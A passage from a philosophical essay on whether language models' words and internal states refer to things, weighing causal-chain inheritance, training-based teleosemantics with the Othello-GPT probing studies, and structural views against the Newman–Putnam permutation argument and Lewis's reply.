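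A case where the description is wrong can test the two possibilities. Suppose the model has put the only window on the right. If "Otto" refers to whatever fits the description "the left-hand window", it refers to nothing. But suppose the model consistently uses "Otto" afterward for the characters that make up that window, and adds curtains to them when a user asks it to decorate Otto. It would then be natural to say that "Otto" referred to that window from the start and that the model misdescribed it. In that case the name would depend on a more direct relation, established by the model's production and use of those particular characters.

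Neither possibility explains what turns a string of letters into a name. In the human case, somebody decides to name something. Lederman and Mahowald observe that models' new names would be easy to explain if models had beliefs, desires and intentions. They connect this with interpretationism, the view that a system has such attitudes if and only if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. An interpretationist could hold that the model refers to the window because it intends to. The model would not need to be conscious or especially intelligent, since even a very simple creature could meet the interpretationist's condition.

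If this solution is right and models can intend to introduce a name, they can presumably also intend to use an old name as other people use it. They would then meet Ostertag's condition, and Koch's appeal to design would be unnecessary. But the solution does not settle whether the new name is descriptive. A person can intend to name whatever fits a description, as Le Verrier did, or to name something in front of them. A model that had intentions could perhaps have either kind.

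People reluctant to attribute intentions to models could say that the user gives the name. Green remarks that accidental marks can acquire a meaning if people adopt them, as when people came to treat groups of stars as bears and ladles. On this account, "Otto" begins to refer when a user who can see the drawing adopts the name. That is plausible for a conversation, but it does not cover a label that a model invents for its own later use, such as the name of a file that no person opens.

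### What inheritance leaves open about the model itself

If the inheritance view is right about old names, "Peano" would refer to the same man in the output of a model that had read thousands of pages about him and a model that had read only Luke's misleading sentence. The two models would nevertheless store very different information. Conversely, the models trained on English and English* would be internally identical, but their words would refer to different things. We can therefore infer almost nothing about a model's internal state from the referents its words inherit.

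Descriptions may still play a large part in a model's internal state when it uses a name. When a user asks where Peano worked, the model might retrieve stored facts about an Italian mathematician, or use an internal label for him that lists none of his properties. Both are compatible with a causal chain from the man to the word. Experiments on activations bear on the inheritance view only through certain questions, such as whether a model keeps two people with the same name apart, or whether anything in it plays the role that Hattiangadi and Schoubye give to implicit intentions.

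The view also leaves open whether a model's internal states are about anything. The name "Peano" on a printed page can refer to Peano without any state of the paper representing him. Similarly, a model's use of "Peano" might refer to him because of the word's history, even if the activations behind it are only steps in a calculation about text.

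## The view that training gives internal states their referents

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), by the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, argues that some of a language model's internal states, and not only its words, are about things outside language because training selected those states for the information they carry. If so, a state refers to something because of the state's function, and the thing need not fit any description stored in the model.

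### From symbols to vectors

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem, the question of how the symbols in a computer program could mean anything except to the people who read them. He imagined someone who knows no language trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry leads only to more characters, so the learner never gets from the characters to the things they stand for. Programs of the time, which manipulated symbols by explicit rules, seemed to have the same problem.

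Language models compute with vectors. These are not arbitrary, since training gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, but this relates words only to other words. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore ask how a vector could be about dogs or uranium, whether or not anybody interprets it that way. They call this the vector grounding problem, and add that solving it would not show that a model understands language or has a mind.

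Researchers use the word "grounding" for at least five different relations:

- Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing in the world that it is about, such as the word "dog" to dogs.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects a word to sensory or motor representations, such as a mental image of a dog.
- Relational grounding connects a word to other words, such as "bachelor" to "unmarried".
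- Communicative grounding connects two speakers' uses of a word, as when they check that they mean the same thing by it.
- Epistemic grounding connects a word to stored facts, such as the rules in a medical database.

Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem. Harnad's own solution was sensorimotor grounding, but a mental image of a dog is also a representation, and something has to make it an image of dogs. The same is true of database entries and of whatever two speakers have in their heads when they agree. The word "dog" can't get its whole meaning from its relations to other expressions, though a few words, such as "and", may.

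Their argument also limits what descriptivism can explain. A stored description of Peano as an Italian mathematician is made of other representations. Even if a model's word "Peano" refers by description, something other than description must eventually explain how the parts of that description refer.

### Information and function

Coelho Mollo and Millière base their answer on teleosemantics, a family of theories on which what a state represents depends on its function. To represent something in the world, an internal state must carry information about it, as smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. A history of selection must also have given the state the function of carrying that information.

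The first condition is too weak on its own, because every effect carries information about its causes. It also makes misrepresentation impossible. Millière and Buckner give the example of a state in a frog's brain that is usually caused by flies but occasionally by bees. If the state represented whatever caused it, it would represent "fly or bee" and would be correct even when a bee caused it.

Functions supply the missing standard. The function of hearts is to pump blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping blood, which is why there are hearts today. A failing heart still has that function. Similarly, if the frog's ancestors survived because the brain state led them to flies, a frog whose brain goes into that state at the sight of a bee has made a mistake. Learning can also select states within a single lifetime.

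Researchers can look for mistakes of this kind inside a model. When a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, Millière and Buckner suggest checking whether a probe reads "plural" from the activations, and then shifting the activations toward "singular". If the model then writes the right verb, wrong information about the subject probably caused the error. But neither step shows that the state's function is to carry that information, because a state's function depends on its history.

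Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that, on this view, an untrained network's states would refer to nothing even if its random starting values happened to match a trained model's. Like Wheeler's accidental duplicate, the network would produce the same output as the trained model, but no training would have selected its states. Even brief fine-tuning would start to give those states functions.

### Fine-tuning for accuracy

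A model trained on text can meet the first condition indirectly, through the people who wrote the text, just as most people can think about enriched uranium although they have only heard or read about it.

The second condition is harder to meet, and Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning to argue that models can meet it. Their example is direct preference optimization. For each question, judges mark the more truthful of two answers. Training then makes the preferred answer more probable and the other less so, while keeping the model close to its earlier behaviour.

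Suppose one pair consists of "Peano taught in Turin" and "Peano taught in Vienna". An internal state that carries information about where Peano worked helps make the first answer more probable, so training tends to preserve or strengthen it. Over many such pairs, states last because they carry information about the world, and so they acquire the function of carrying it. The model doesn't have to be reliable, because a state can have a function and fail to perform it, as a damaged heart does. Some state has failed in this way when the model invents a fact.

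Grindrod objects that models were already impressive without fine-tuning, so it would be odd if this fairly marginal procedure determined whether their states are about things. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is and whether its states are about things are separate questions. Many simple animals have states that are about things in their surroundings, and a complicated system could produce remarkable output without any such states. The reply works, but it means that whether a model's states are about things depends a great deal on what fine-tuning actually rewards.

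### The world or the raters' opinions

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that models fail the second condition because a judge can only reward what the judge believes to be true. It concludes that a pretrained model's states represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them toward human beliefs rather than the world.

Suppose all the judges who rate a model's answers believe that Einstein invented the atomic bomb. They will prefer answers that agree, and training will strengthen whatever internal states produce those answers. Training therefore favours a state that tracks the judges' opinions over one that tracks the facts when the judges are wrong, and rewards both equally when they are right.

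A defender could reply that selection nearly always works through some intermediary. The frog's eye responds to small dark moving shapes, so the frog will also snap at a pellet. We still say its detector's function is to find flies, because eating flies kept the frog's ancestors alive. For a model, the intermediary might be judges' opinions, as long as the judges check the facts and mostly get them right.

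However, the frog gets no food from a pellet, whereas the model gets its full reward for repeating a mistake that the judges share. The argument from fine-tuning is therefore strong on matters that judges can check and weak on those where they are systematically wrong. It is stronger still when the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, as when developers reward a model for writing a program that passes its tests.

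### Cojocariu's objection

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, accepts that training selects some internal states over others, but argues that it selects them for producing suitable language. A frog whose detector misfires goes hungry, so the world that the detector represents also selects it. A language model only has to produce suitable text. Raters judge that text by standards such as factual accuracy, but the model receives only a score, so its connection to the world depends on theirs.

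Cojocariu also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. The frog's detector is coupled to the fly, so it stops responding when the fly leaves. Fires are among the remote causes of a model's states, through the people who wrote about them, but no fire controls those states now. Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. They soon use "outside" to mean a deadly near-vacuum, but the model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until somebody trains it on text the settlers have written.

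The best reply to the point about coupling is that it would rule out too much. Aristotle has been dead for over two thousand years, so no change in him now could affect what a historian thinks. The historian is connected to him only by causal ancestry, but still thinks about him. The story about Mars may even help the other side, since the model's suggestion is terrible advice because it is false of the place outside the settlers' door, and it could not be false of that place unless it were about that place.

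It is not obviously a problem either that a trainer does the selecting. A trainer decides when a guide dog has earned a reward, but the dog's states still come to track kerbs. Unlike the dog, a model trained on text can't see anything, which matters if reference requires perception or experience. Cojocariu's claim that grounding begins in an organism's experience, before language, is about acquaintance, and it doesn't imply that a state without such experience behind it has no referent.

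### Prediction and a board game

Before fine-tuning, a model learns only to predict the next token. The philosopher Patrick Butlin doubted in 2021 that this objective could give an internal state a function that involves the world. A state might help to predict "Turin" after "Peano taught in" because sentences like that are common, and it would help just as much if they were all false.

Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that prediction may be only the immediate function of an internal state. The same fact can be written about in many ways, and a network has limited room to memorise sentences, so it can often predict text more efficiently by representing what the sentences are about. They think this happens only in limited domains, and their main example is a model that learned to play a board game.

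Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on transcripts of the game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc between itself and another of the player's own, and trapped discs change colour. The transcripts listed only the squares the players chose, and the model received no rules or depiction of the board.

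After the model was trained on 20 million computer-generated games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time in games it had not seen, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the activations. Linear probes, the simplest kind, were wrong more than 20% of the time at every layer. Probes that were small neural networks had an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% when applied to an untrained network.

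To test whether the model used this information, the researchers changed its activations until the probe's output showed a different colour for one disc. They repeated the change at each later layer because the model's remaining computations would otherwise have restored the original board. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board instead of the actual one. It also cautions that a nonlinear probe is powerful enough that the probe, rather than the model, might have worked out the board.

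*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), a follow-up by Neel Nanda and two colleagues, largely removed this worry by showing that simple linear probes succeed when they classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of "black", "white" or "empty". The model represents each disc relative to the player about to move. Adding and subtracting vectors along the directions the probes found was enough to control the model's predictions. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game for *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) and concluded that all of them had learned the board's layout.

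Millière and Buckner cite work suggesting that Othello-GPT tracks the board with many local rules, some of which conflict, rather than with a single consistent method. This counts against the idea that the model represents the whole game coherently, but an internal state could still carry information about one square even if a mix of local rules produced it.

### What training selected the board states for

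Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, tested something close to the second condition. They measured which parts of the training signal produced the model's record of each square, and compared squares that affect which moves are legal next with squares that don't.

For squares that matter to the next move, the pressure to predict that move clearly helped produce the record. The 95% confidence interval for its influence was 2.85 to 12.38 on the study's scale. For the other squares, the interval was −4.69 to 2.74, which is consistent with no influence.

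The model recorded these squares anyway, for two reasons. Its predictions of later moves can use what it computed earlier, so information that is useless now may be useful ten moves later. It also applies the same parameters at every point in the game, so if training strengthened a computation because it helps at one point, the model performs it at the others too.

In the first of these cases, training selected the record for the information it carries, although the benefit comes later. The second case looks more like a by-product. Hearts thump, but thumping is not their function, because the sound did nothing to help animals survive. Some of the model's states may likewise carry information about a square without that being their function. A successful probe, even combined with a successful intervention, would not show whether a state has that function.

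Generalising from Othello to Peano faces a further problem. A program generated the 20 million games by choosing legal moves at random, so the "board" is just the position that follows from the transcript and the rules. A state that perfectly tracks the transcript's consequences will therefore perfectly track the board too. Li and colleagues also trained a model on championship games between people, but there too a correct transcript determined the position.

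When ordinary text is wrong about the things it describes, a model predicts the text better by tracking what people write than by tracking the things themselves. Butlin's doubt therefore still applies to most of what language models learn in pretraining, and Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves call their argument from pretraining tentative.

### Why images and bodies are not enough

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that an AI system doesn't need a camera or a robotic body to solve the grounding problem, because fine-tuning on text can already give its internal states the right functions. They also hold that adding either one would not be sufficient.

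The model CLIP learns to match images with their captions. It is trained on batches of images and captions, and its vectors are adjusted so that matching pairs become more alike and mismatched pairs less alike. This connects words to pictures, which is sensorimotor grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that this training gives CLIP's states the function of tracking anything beyond what the matching task requires.

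SayCan is a robotic system in which a language model breaks an instruction into simple steps and a separate controller carries them out. Nobody retrains the language model on whether the robot succeeds, so its states keep the functions they had before anyone connected it to a robot. This would be different for a system whose training rewards successful action, such as recent robots trained on vision and action together.

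The conclusion about SayCan follows directly from the theory, but the conclusion about CLIP is less secure. If tracking the board can be the most efficient way to predict Othello moves, tracking dogs could be the most efficient way to match photographs of dogs with captions about them. A photograph is also less likely than a sentence to misrepresent a dog, since the dog helped to produce the photograph. Anyone who accepts the argument about Othello seems to have at least as good a reason to accept a similar argument about CLIP.

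### One individual or a kind

A frog's detector has the function of finding flies in general, not one particular fly, because any fly would have fed the frog's ancestors. If selection can produce only general functions like this, it might explain how a state could be about mathematicians in general but not how it could be about Peano. Coelho Mollo and Millière set aside the traditional worries about how determinate content is because they consider them misguided in a scientific theory. But a theory of direct reference has to explain why a state is about one man and not about whoever fits a certain profile.

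Fine-tuning differs from the frog's case in one helpful way. Whether "Peano taught in Turin" should be rewarded depends on where Peano himself taught, not on any other mathematician's career.

Yet suppose that the model gets only one claim about Peano from the training text and the judges, the false claim that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Training then preserves a state that helps the model produce that sentence. We could describe the state as being for carrying information about Peano that contains an error, or for carrying information about the discoverer of the proof, who was Gödel. The history of rewards is the same either way, so the state's function alone does not determine which description is correct. To choose between them, we would have to look at where the name or the information came from, as Kripke and Evans did.

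Another difficulty concerns people whom a user mentions for the first time, such as a cousin called Petra. The model was never trained on anything about Petra, so training cannot have selected a state for carrying information about her. One possible answer draws on vision, where certain brain cells have the general function of detecting an edge at a certain place in view, and represent whichever edge is there now. Similarly, a model could have states with the general function of tracking whoever the user is talking about. Selection in training would explain only what these states are for, and the model's present connection to Petra, through the user's message, would determine that they represent her.

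Othello-GPT seems to work like this. A state can have the function of recording the disc on a certain square in the current game, and the transcript determines which game that is. But sometimes a transcript is not enough. *MetaOthello* (2026) examined transformers trained on several versions of Othello with different rules. Some move sequences are possible in two versions but lead to different boards, so the model has to combine the legal next moves from both to predict well. If nothing else indicates which version is being played, there may be no fact about which board the model's states represent.

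### Contents that match no human concept

The pressures that shape a model in training are very different from those that shape a person. In a 2026 post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's states may therefore represent things that no human concept picks out. In Othello-GPT, a mild example, researchers first looked for black and white discs, but the model was sorting them into "mine" and "yours". People easily understood that distinction once somebody thought of it. A model trained on most of the internet might group things in ways that are much harder to put into words.

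The view that training gives internal states their referents can conflict with the view that words inherit their referents from human text. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a model's output gets its meaning from the internal states that produce it, and they accept that users could therefore misinterpret the output. Suppose the state behind a model's word "elm" has the function of tracking elms and a few beeches that writers tend to describe similarly. On their view, the word should apply to those beeches too. On the inheritance view, it applies only to elms, as Putnam's did.

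The inheritance view seems right about the word, because a speaker's confused idea of elms doesn't change what "elm" means in English. But the internal state's function might still determine what that state is about. The word and the state could then have different referents. For example, a model could write a true sentence about elms while the state that produced it was about a slightly different group of trees.

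## The view that stored structure does the referring

The inheritance view explains reference by the history of a word, and the functional view explains it by the history of a network's training. On a third view, relations stored in the model determine what its words and states are about. These include which words occur together and how one vector lies relative to another. When a model answers a question about Peano, it has only the user's text and what it has stored, which consists largely of such relations. On this view, "Peano" refers to whoever has the right place in the whole structure, so reference works by description.

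Luke's case is an obvious problem for this view because the one sentence he had stored about Peano was true of Gödel instead. Descriptivists usually respond that he had stored more than that.

### Writing the causal chain into the description

The philosopher David Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, argues that descriptivists have learned enough from their critics to withstand them. He prefers a version he calls causal descriptivism, in which a name still refers to whatever fits a description, but the description is largely about causes. Luke's description might be "the man the writer of that article was referring to", which fits Peano and not Gödel. Someone who can't tell elms from beeches can think of beeches as the things that led, through other people, to his own use of the word "beech".

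Lewis (1997), in *Naming the Colours*, gives the sample description "the place I have heard of under the name 'Taromeo'". Kroon's *Causal descriptivism* is also about this view. *In Defense of Historical Chain-Descriptivism* turns every link of Kripke's chain into a description. Each speaker associates the name with whatever the person they learned it from uses it to refer to. The name refers if these descriptions lead back to whoever started the series, and to only one object.

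Lewis thought that Kripke's causal theory often works, but less often than philosophers suppose. Sometimes an ordinary description does better, and sometimes the two conflict. A causal description can join the cluster of other descriptions, and the name then refers to whatever fits the cluster best.

If a user insists that everything a large language model has written about Peano is false, the model can fall back on such a description, "the person people call Peano". Being able to produce the description doesn't show that it determines the referent each time the model writes the name. Suppose a small model trained only on railway timetables has no internal state that stands for names, writers or referring. If a model had to represent such a description in order to refer, the small model's word "Dartmouth" would refer to nothing, while a large model's would refer to the town, even though both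 models got the name from people who used it for the town.

Small children raise the same difficulty, since they use names before they could understand a description of how other people use them. Causal descriptivists can answer that the knowledge is tacit, but then the description seems unnecessary. If a child's use of a name comes from people who used it for Peano, that connection can fix the referent without the child describing it, and a mistaken belief in such a connection won't create one. The philosopher Scott Soames objects that causal descriptivists confuse an observer's account of how people acquire words with something the speakers have in mind.

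The description would also need different wording for a model, which learned "Aristotle" from a vast number of texts and not from anyone in particular. It would have to be something like "whoever the writers behind this word were referring to". The phrase "this word" picks out the model's own use of the name without describing it. Lewis allows descriptions to mention the speaker or a particular utterance, but such a description depends on at least one thing that the speaker picks out by some means other than description.

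### Conceptual role

Descriptions are only one kind of stored structure. According to conceptual role theories, the meaning of a word or inner state consists in its connections to others, especially the inferences it supports. For example, part of the meaning of "car" is that anyone who buys a car buys a vehicle.

Such a theory need not be about reference. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, the computer scientist Anders Søgaard (2025) reports that Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill credit language models with this kind of meaning but deny that the models have reference. Piantadosi and Hill point out that many meaningful terms have no discernible referent.

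Lewis explains how a role could nevertheless lead to a referent. Thermodynamics includes many claims about entropy. Together these claims specify a role, and "entropy" names whatever occupies it. A theory can introduce several names at once in the same way. Lewis imagines a detective who thinks a couple committed a series of murders, and who calls them Jack the Ripper and Jill the Slasher. If one pair of people did what he thinks the couple did, and are related as he thinks they are, both names acquire referents together. On the most ambitious version of the structural view, a language model's entire vocabulary acquires referents this way.

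Defining words in terms of one another can go wrong. Lewis considers defining red as the surface property that typically causes experiences of red, and an experience of red as the inner state that red things typically cause. Both statements are true, but they are nearly useless to someone who needs both definitions. Green and experiences of green are related in the same way, so a learner can't work out from these definitions which colour is red.

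Søgaard sorts the debate about language models into five positions. According to these, models have:

- no semantics at all
- inferential meaning only, as Piantadosi and Hill hold
- reference as well, because their internal structure resembles the structure of the world
- reference as well, because they take part in chains of communication
- reference only once fine-tuning on human feedback has turned them into chatbots

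He defends a sixth position, which combines structure with chains. He suggests that colour words get their reference more naturally from structure, and proper names from chains.

Søgaard's best evidence for the role of structure comes from translation. Models of different languages arrange their word vectors so similarly that software can build a bilingual dictionary by lining up the two arrangements, without any sample translations. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if models had learned only syntax and inference. But pairing "dog" with "Hund" shows only that the words have similar places in the two languages, not what either word is about. Researchers have also aligned language models with image models, but there the photographs provide a connection to dogs, so the text model's structure doesn't have to. Søgaard calls the result weak referential semantics, meaning reference to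 some representation of the world and not to the world in itself.

He also offers two arguments against relying on history alone. First, suppose two models learn from the same text but start from different random values. Both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because of "slams" and the other because of the irrelevant word "Benny". Their histories are alike, yet the first seems to understand more. That is a good reason to look inside a model when asking what it understands, but "door" could still refer to doors in both models' output. Second, he argues that it would be absurd if one of two networks with identical parameters could refer to things and the other could not. Many people will share this intuition, but it conflicts with Putnam's verdict on Twin Earth.

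### An internalist who denies that models refer

In *On the referential capacity of language models*, the cognitive scientists Baggio and Murphy reply to Mandelkern and Linzen from the opposing, internalist position, which explains meaning by what happens in the mind of a language user. They argue that causal histories may account for names and words such as "water", but that it is hard to say what the history of "democracy" would lead back to. Words such as "here" raise another difficulty, since a language model has no obvious location for them to refer to.

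They also argue that even where an outside connection helps determine a referent, it matters because of facts about the speaker's mind. An English speaker's "Peano" would then depend on a causal chain only because of how that speaker's mind treats names. This is a reasonable point about people, and it is compatible with the chain then determining whom the name refers to.

In their view, Luke's message and the ants' trail give a reader exactly the same data, but we suppose Luke meant something. They then ask whether it would matter philosophically if a model learned from photographs of ant trails that happened to spell out English sentences, and wrote as fluently as one trained on Wikipedia. They think the answer is obvious, presumably no. But Mandelkern and Linzen would predict that answer, because no line of use connects the trails to Peano. If anything, the example is awkward for the structural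 view, since the two models could have stored the same relations.

Baggio and Murphy hold that models lack the mental structures that connect language to the world in people, and they do not conclude that a model's stored structure does the referring. They still want to call a chatbot's biography of Peano false when it contains errors, so they propose that a model's output can be about a subject without the model referring to anything. On this proposal, a model's summary of physics papers is about electrons because the same text would be about electrons if a person had written it. The text gets its subject from human language, not from the model's internal states, though those states may explain how the model keeps to the subject.

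### Referential profiles

In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, the physicist Joo Yull Rhee (2026) thinks that both sides conceive of reference too simply, as a hook connecting one word to one object. Rhee instead proposes a "referential profile", an organised set of descriptions, memories, inferences, feelings and habits of correction that lets people converge on the same thing. One person may connect Paris with the Louvre and another with a childhood trip, but they can still talk about the same city because each can distinguish it from Paris, Texas, and correct someone who calls it the capital of Germany.

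A language model never took childhood trips, but it learns from text written by people who did. Rhee concludes that if a model can refer at all, its reference "will not arise by bypassing relational structure".

The way models learn gives this claim some support. At each step the network compares its final activation with a vector for every token in its vocabulary, and the closeness of the match largely determines that token's score. It then converts the scores into probabilities. If *p* is the probability the model gave a token, training raises the score of the correct token in proportion to 1 − *p* and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to *p*. Suppose the correct token after "Paris is the capital of" is "France", and the model gives "France" a probability of 0.7 and "Texas" 0.1. Training then raises the score of "France" in proportion to 0.3 and lowers that of "Texas"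 in proportion to 0.1. Everything the model learns about Paris in pretraining comes from comparisons like this, between words that fit a context better or worse.

Rhee also cites a feature that Anthropic found in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature is a pattern in the model's activations associated with the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge. So the model had combined several tokens into something that works as a unit and affected what it wrote. It remains unclear whether that unit is more like a bundle of descriptions or a label.

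Even if a model refers through stored structure, the referent doesn't have to fit that structure. A newspaper can print a photograph only as a pattern of dots. But a photograph of Clara is of Clara and not her identical twin Dora, even if the dots match both women equally well, because Clara was in front of the camera. Rhee largely accepts this. In Rhee's account, relational structure is the medium through which a model could refer, but its reference still comes from what people do and write. A profile can explain how a model distinguishes the two cities called Paris in a conversation without having to explain why the name belongs to either of them.

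### Six ways to name three cities

The main objection to the view that structure alone fixes reference is mathematical. Suppose a network has stored three names, "Oslo", "Paris" and "Rome", and the world contains only those three cities. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to assign each name a different city.

Suppose first that the network has stored only that each city is different from the other two. This relation is symmetric, meaning that if it holds in one direction it also holds in the other. Here it holds between every pair, so all six assignments make the stored information true. Knowing that the relation is "is a different city from" doesn't rule out any of them.

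Now suppose that the network has stored an asymmetric relation, N. It holds from "Oslo" to "Paris", from "Paris" to "Rome" and from "Oslo" to "Rome". If N means "is north of", only the usual assignment makes all three claims true. But nothing in the network labels N as "is north of". It is just another part of the structure, and it needs an interpretation as much as the names do. Each of the six assignments works under some reading of N:

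| If N means | "Oslo" refers to | "Paris" refers to | "Rome" refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| is north of | Oslo | Paris | Rome |
| is south of | Rome | Paris | Oslo |
| is west of | Paris | Oslo | Rome |
| is east of | Rome | Oslo | Paris |
| is nearer to Paris than | Paris | Rome | Oslo |
| is farther from Paris than | Oslo | Rome | Paris |

More stored relations would rule out some of these simple readings, but we can produce others from any reshuffling *f* of the things in the world. Each name that referred to *x* now refers to *f*(*x*), and each relation now holds between *f*(*x*) and *f*(*y*) exactly when it used to hold between *x* and *y*. Every sentence that was true before is still true. There are 3,628,800 ways to assign ten names to ten different things, and each keeps the same sentences true under a suitable reading of the relations.

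In the 1970s and 1980s, Putnam argued that a theory that is ideal by every test we could apply cannot turn out to be false. Lewis credits the mathematician Max Newman with anticipating the argument in a 1928 criticism of Russell. As Lewis reconstructs it, if words refer to whatever makes our total theory true, then almost any consistent theory will be true, because a world with enough things in it always offers some suitable assignment of referents. If a language model's words referred in this way, the model could hardly ever be wrong. If it had stored that Peano taught in Vienna, some assignment of referents to "Peano", "taught" and "Vienna" would make this true.

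Søgaard answers that language models escape Newman's objection because the measure of distance between their vectors is fixed, and because people can interpret the relations the models store. But a fixed measure determines only how the vectors relate to one another. Even if N were a precise distance or direction inside the network, all six rows of the table would remain. Counting only relations that people can interpret excludes most of the strange readings, but that restriction isn't part of the stored structure.

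### Lewis's reply

Lewis agrees that structure alone can't fix reference, and looks for something to add. An obvious candidate is causation, which would make "Oslo" refer to the city that people were dealing with when they introduced and used the name. Putnam replied that this is "just more theory". If we add "names refer to what causes their use" to what we believe, the word "causes" needs an interpretation too, and the reshuffling can supply one.

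Lewis replies that this confuses two requirements. The first is that our statement about causes is true, which is easy to satisfy. The second is that the referent actually stands in the causal relation, and reinterpreting our words can't make it do so. The same distinction applies to a language model. A model trained on everything Kripke wrote has stored more sentences about causal chains, but that doesn't determine whether its word "Peano" stands at the end of one.

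Lewis therefore warns causal theorists not to trade their theory for causal descriptivism, which really would be just more theory. Since he prefers causal descriptivism himself, he needs a different constraint, one that comes from the things we refer to. Most ways of grouping things are arbitrary, but some reflect real similarities. Silver things form a more natural class than metal things, and both are far more natural than an arbitrary list. An object made up of the coffee in Lewis's cup, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe is a poor candidate for a referent, though he can refer to it if he tries. For Lewis, the correct interpretation best balances making our beliefs true against giving our words natural referents. Wolfgang Schwarz calls this theory "magnetised global descriptivism".

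Applied to a language model, Lewis's proposal would rule out most of the readings that the recipe produces, so the model could again be wrong. It helps less with the table, because north and south are equally natural and the model would need further information to distinguish them. Lewis admits that undetached parts of rabbits may be only slightly less eligible than whole rabbits. J.R.G. Williams (2005) argues in *Eligibility and Inscrutability* that the proposal is well motivated but severely limited.

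Naturalness can't determine which person a name refers to, because Peano and Gödel are equally natural objects, as are Clara and Dora. If a model has stored only Luke's sentence, the interpretation that best balances truth and naturalness makes "Peano" refer to Gödel. Lewis can avoid this result by adding a causal description, but then the model has to represent that description, and the timetable model suggests that this isn't necessary.

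### Structure that a system uses

Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, looks for the missing constraint in how a system uses its structure. A structural correspondence exists when we can pair internal states with outside things so that relations among the states mirror relations among the things. For example, each "place cell" in a rat's brain is most active when the rat is in a certain place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to excite one another. According to several models of route planning, a rat can use these connections to find the shortest way to a goal before it moves.

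Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared the activations that colour words produce in BERT and two other text-trained language models with a standard map of how people perceive colours. They found a modest but statistically significant correspondence. Williams argues that this does not show that the models represent colours, because correspondences are everywhere and a system must also exploit the correspondence.

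First, the system's processing must be sensitive to the internal relations. Slight differences in hue between neurons might happen to mirror something outside, but nothing in the brain responds to them. Jack Merullo and colleagues found a more promising case in language models. When a model answered that the capital of Poland is Warsaw, certain layers added a particular vector that changed the likely output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector while the model was processing other countries, "China" led to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, but in the rest it changed the answer or at least made the right capital more likely.

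The second condition is that the system's success must depend on how well its structure matches the structure outside it. Distances in a frog's brain might by chance mirror distances between asteroids, but that match doesn't help the frog catch flies. This condition is hard for a model that only takes in and produces text to meet, because its tasks may involve only text. Its structure matches the world's capitals, but it also matches the habits of people who write about capitals, and the second match alone could explain its success.

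Williams separates the two with an imaginary case. Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but hardly anyone hears about it, so people go on writing "Warsaw". A model that nobody has retrained also answers "Warsaw". It fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write. Williams uses the model's training to decide which task it has, much as Coelho Mollo and Millière do, and so treats prediction as the task of a model that has had only pretraining.

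Even a model whose task is prediction might represent real geography as an intermediate step. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, for instance, it might start from the right answer and then alter it. Williams proposes testing this with capitals, because the city that writers most often mention with a country isn't always its capital. "Australia" may appear with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", for example. Researchers could shift a model's activations toward the real pattern of capitals or toward the pattern in the text, and see which shift improves its performance more.

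Yida Chen and colleagues carried out part of such a test in 2023. When they shifted two models' activations away from those matching a city's true latitude and longitude, the models became worse at naming the city's country. But they didn't compare this with the effect of disturbing the match with the text. They also scored the answers for truth, although they had chosen models trained only to predict text. The experiment shows that the models use the structure, but not whether they use it because it matches the world.

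In *Representation in large language models*, the philosopher Cameron Yetman (2025) thinks that a system can represent something even if it doesn't use the representation successfully. Someone who consistently holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but it is still a map of Toronto. Yetman requires only that the system exploit the information in a way that makes its behaviour robust, and leaves open whether a language model's states represent the world or only text. Yetman's view seems right about the map, and it lets a model's states count as representations more easily. But it also makes clearer that using a structure is different from having the right referent.

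### Fixing a referent and using one

Suppose a laboratory has two identical mazes side by side, and a rat has learned its way around the left one. Its place cells match both mazes perfectly. The routes it plans are through the left maze, because it learned that maze and is standing in it. The rat needs the match between its place cells and the maze to find its way, but the match doesn't determine which maze the rat is thinking about, assuming rats can think about mazes.

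The same seems to be true of a language model and most of the individuals it names. Its stored relations let it distinguish Paris, France, from Paris, Texas, answer questions about Peano, and detect when a new claim conflicts with an old one. They can also affect how likely its statements are to be true. But Luke's case still counts against the view that they determine who "Peano" refers to. Rhee's claim is therefore plausible as an account of how a model uses a name, but much less plausible as an account of what fixes the name's referent.

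Structure probably does fix the referent in some cases, as a description did for "Neptune". Theoretical terms such as "entropy" may also refer to whatever fills a certain role. But in these cases the description gives a new word its referent by using words that already have referents, and a structure in which nothing yet refers cannot do that.

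## Acquaintance, mental files and what a direct relation would require

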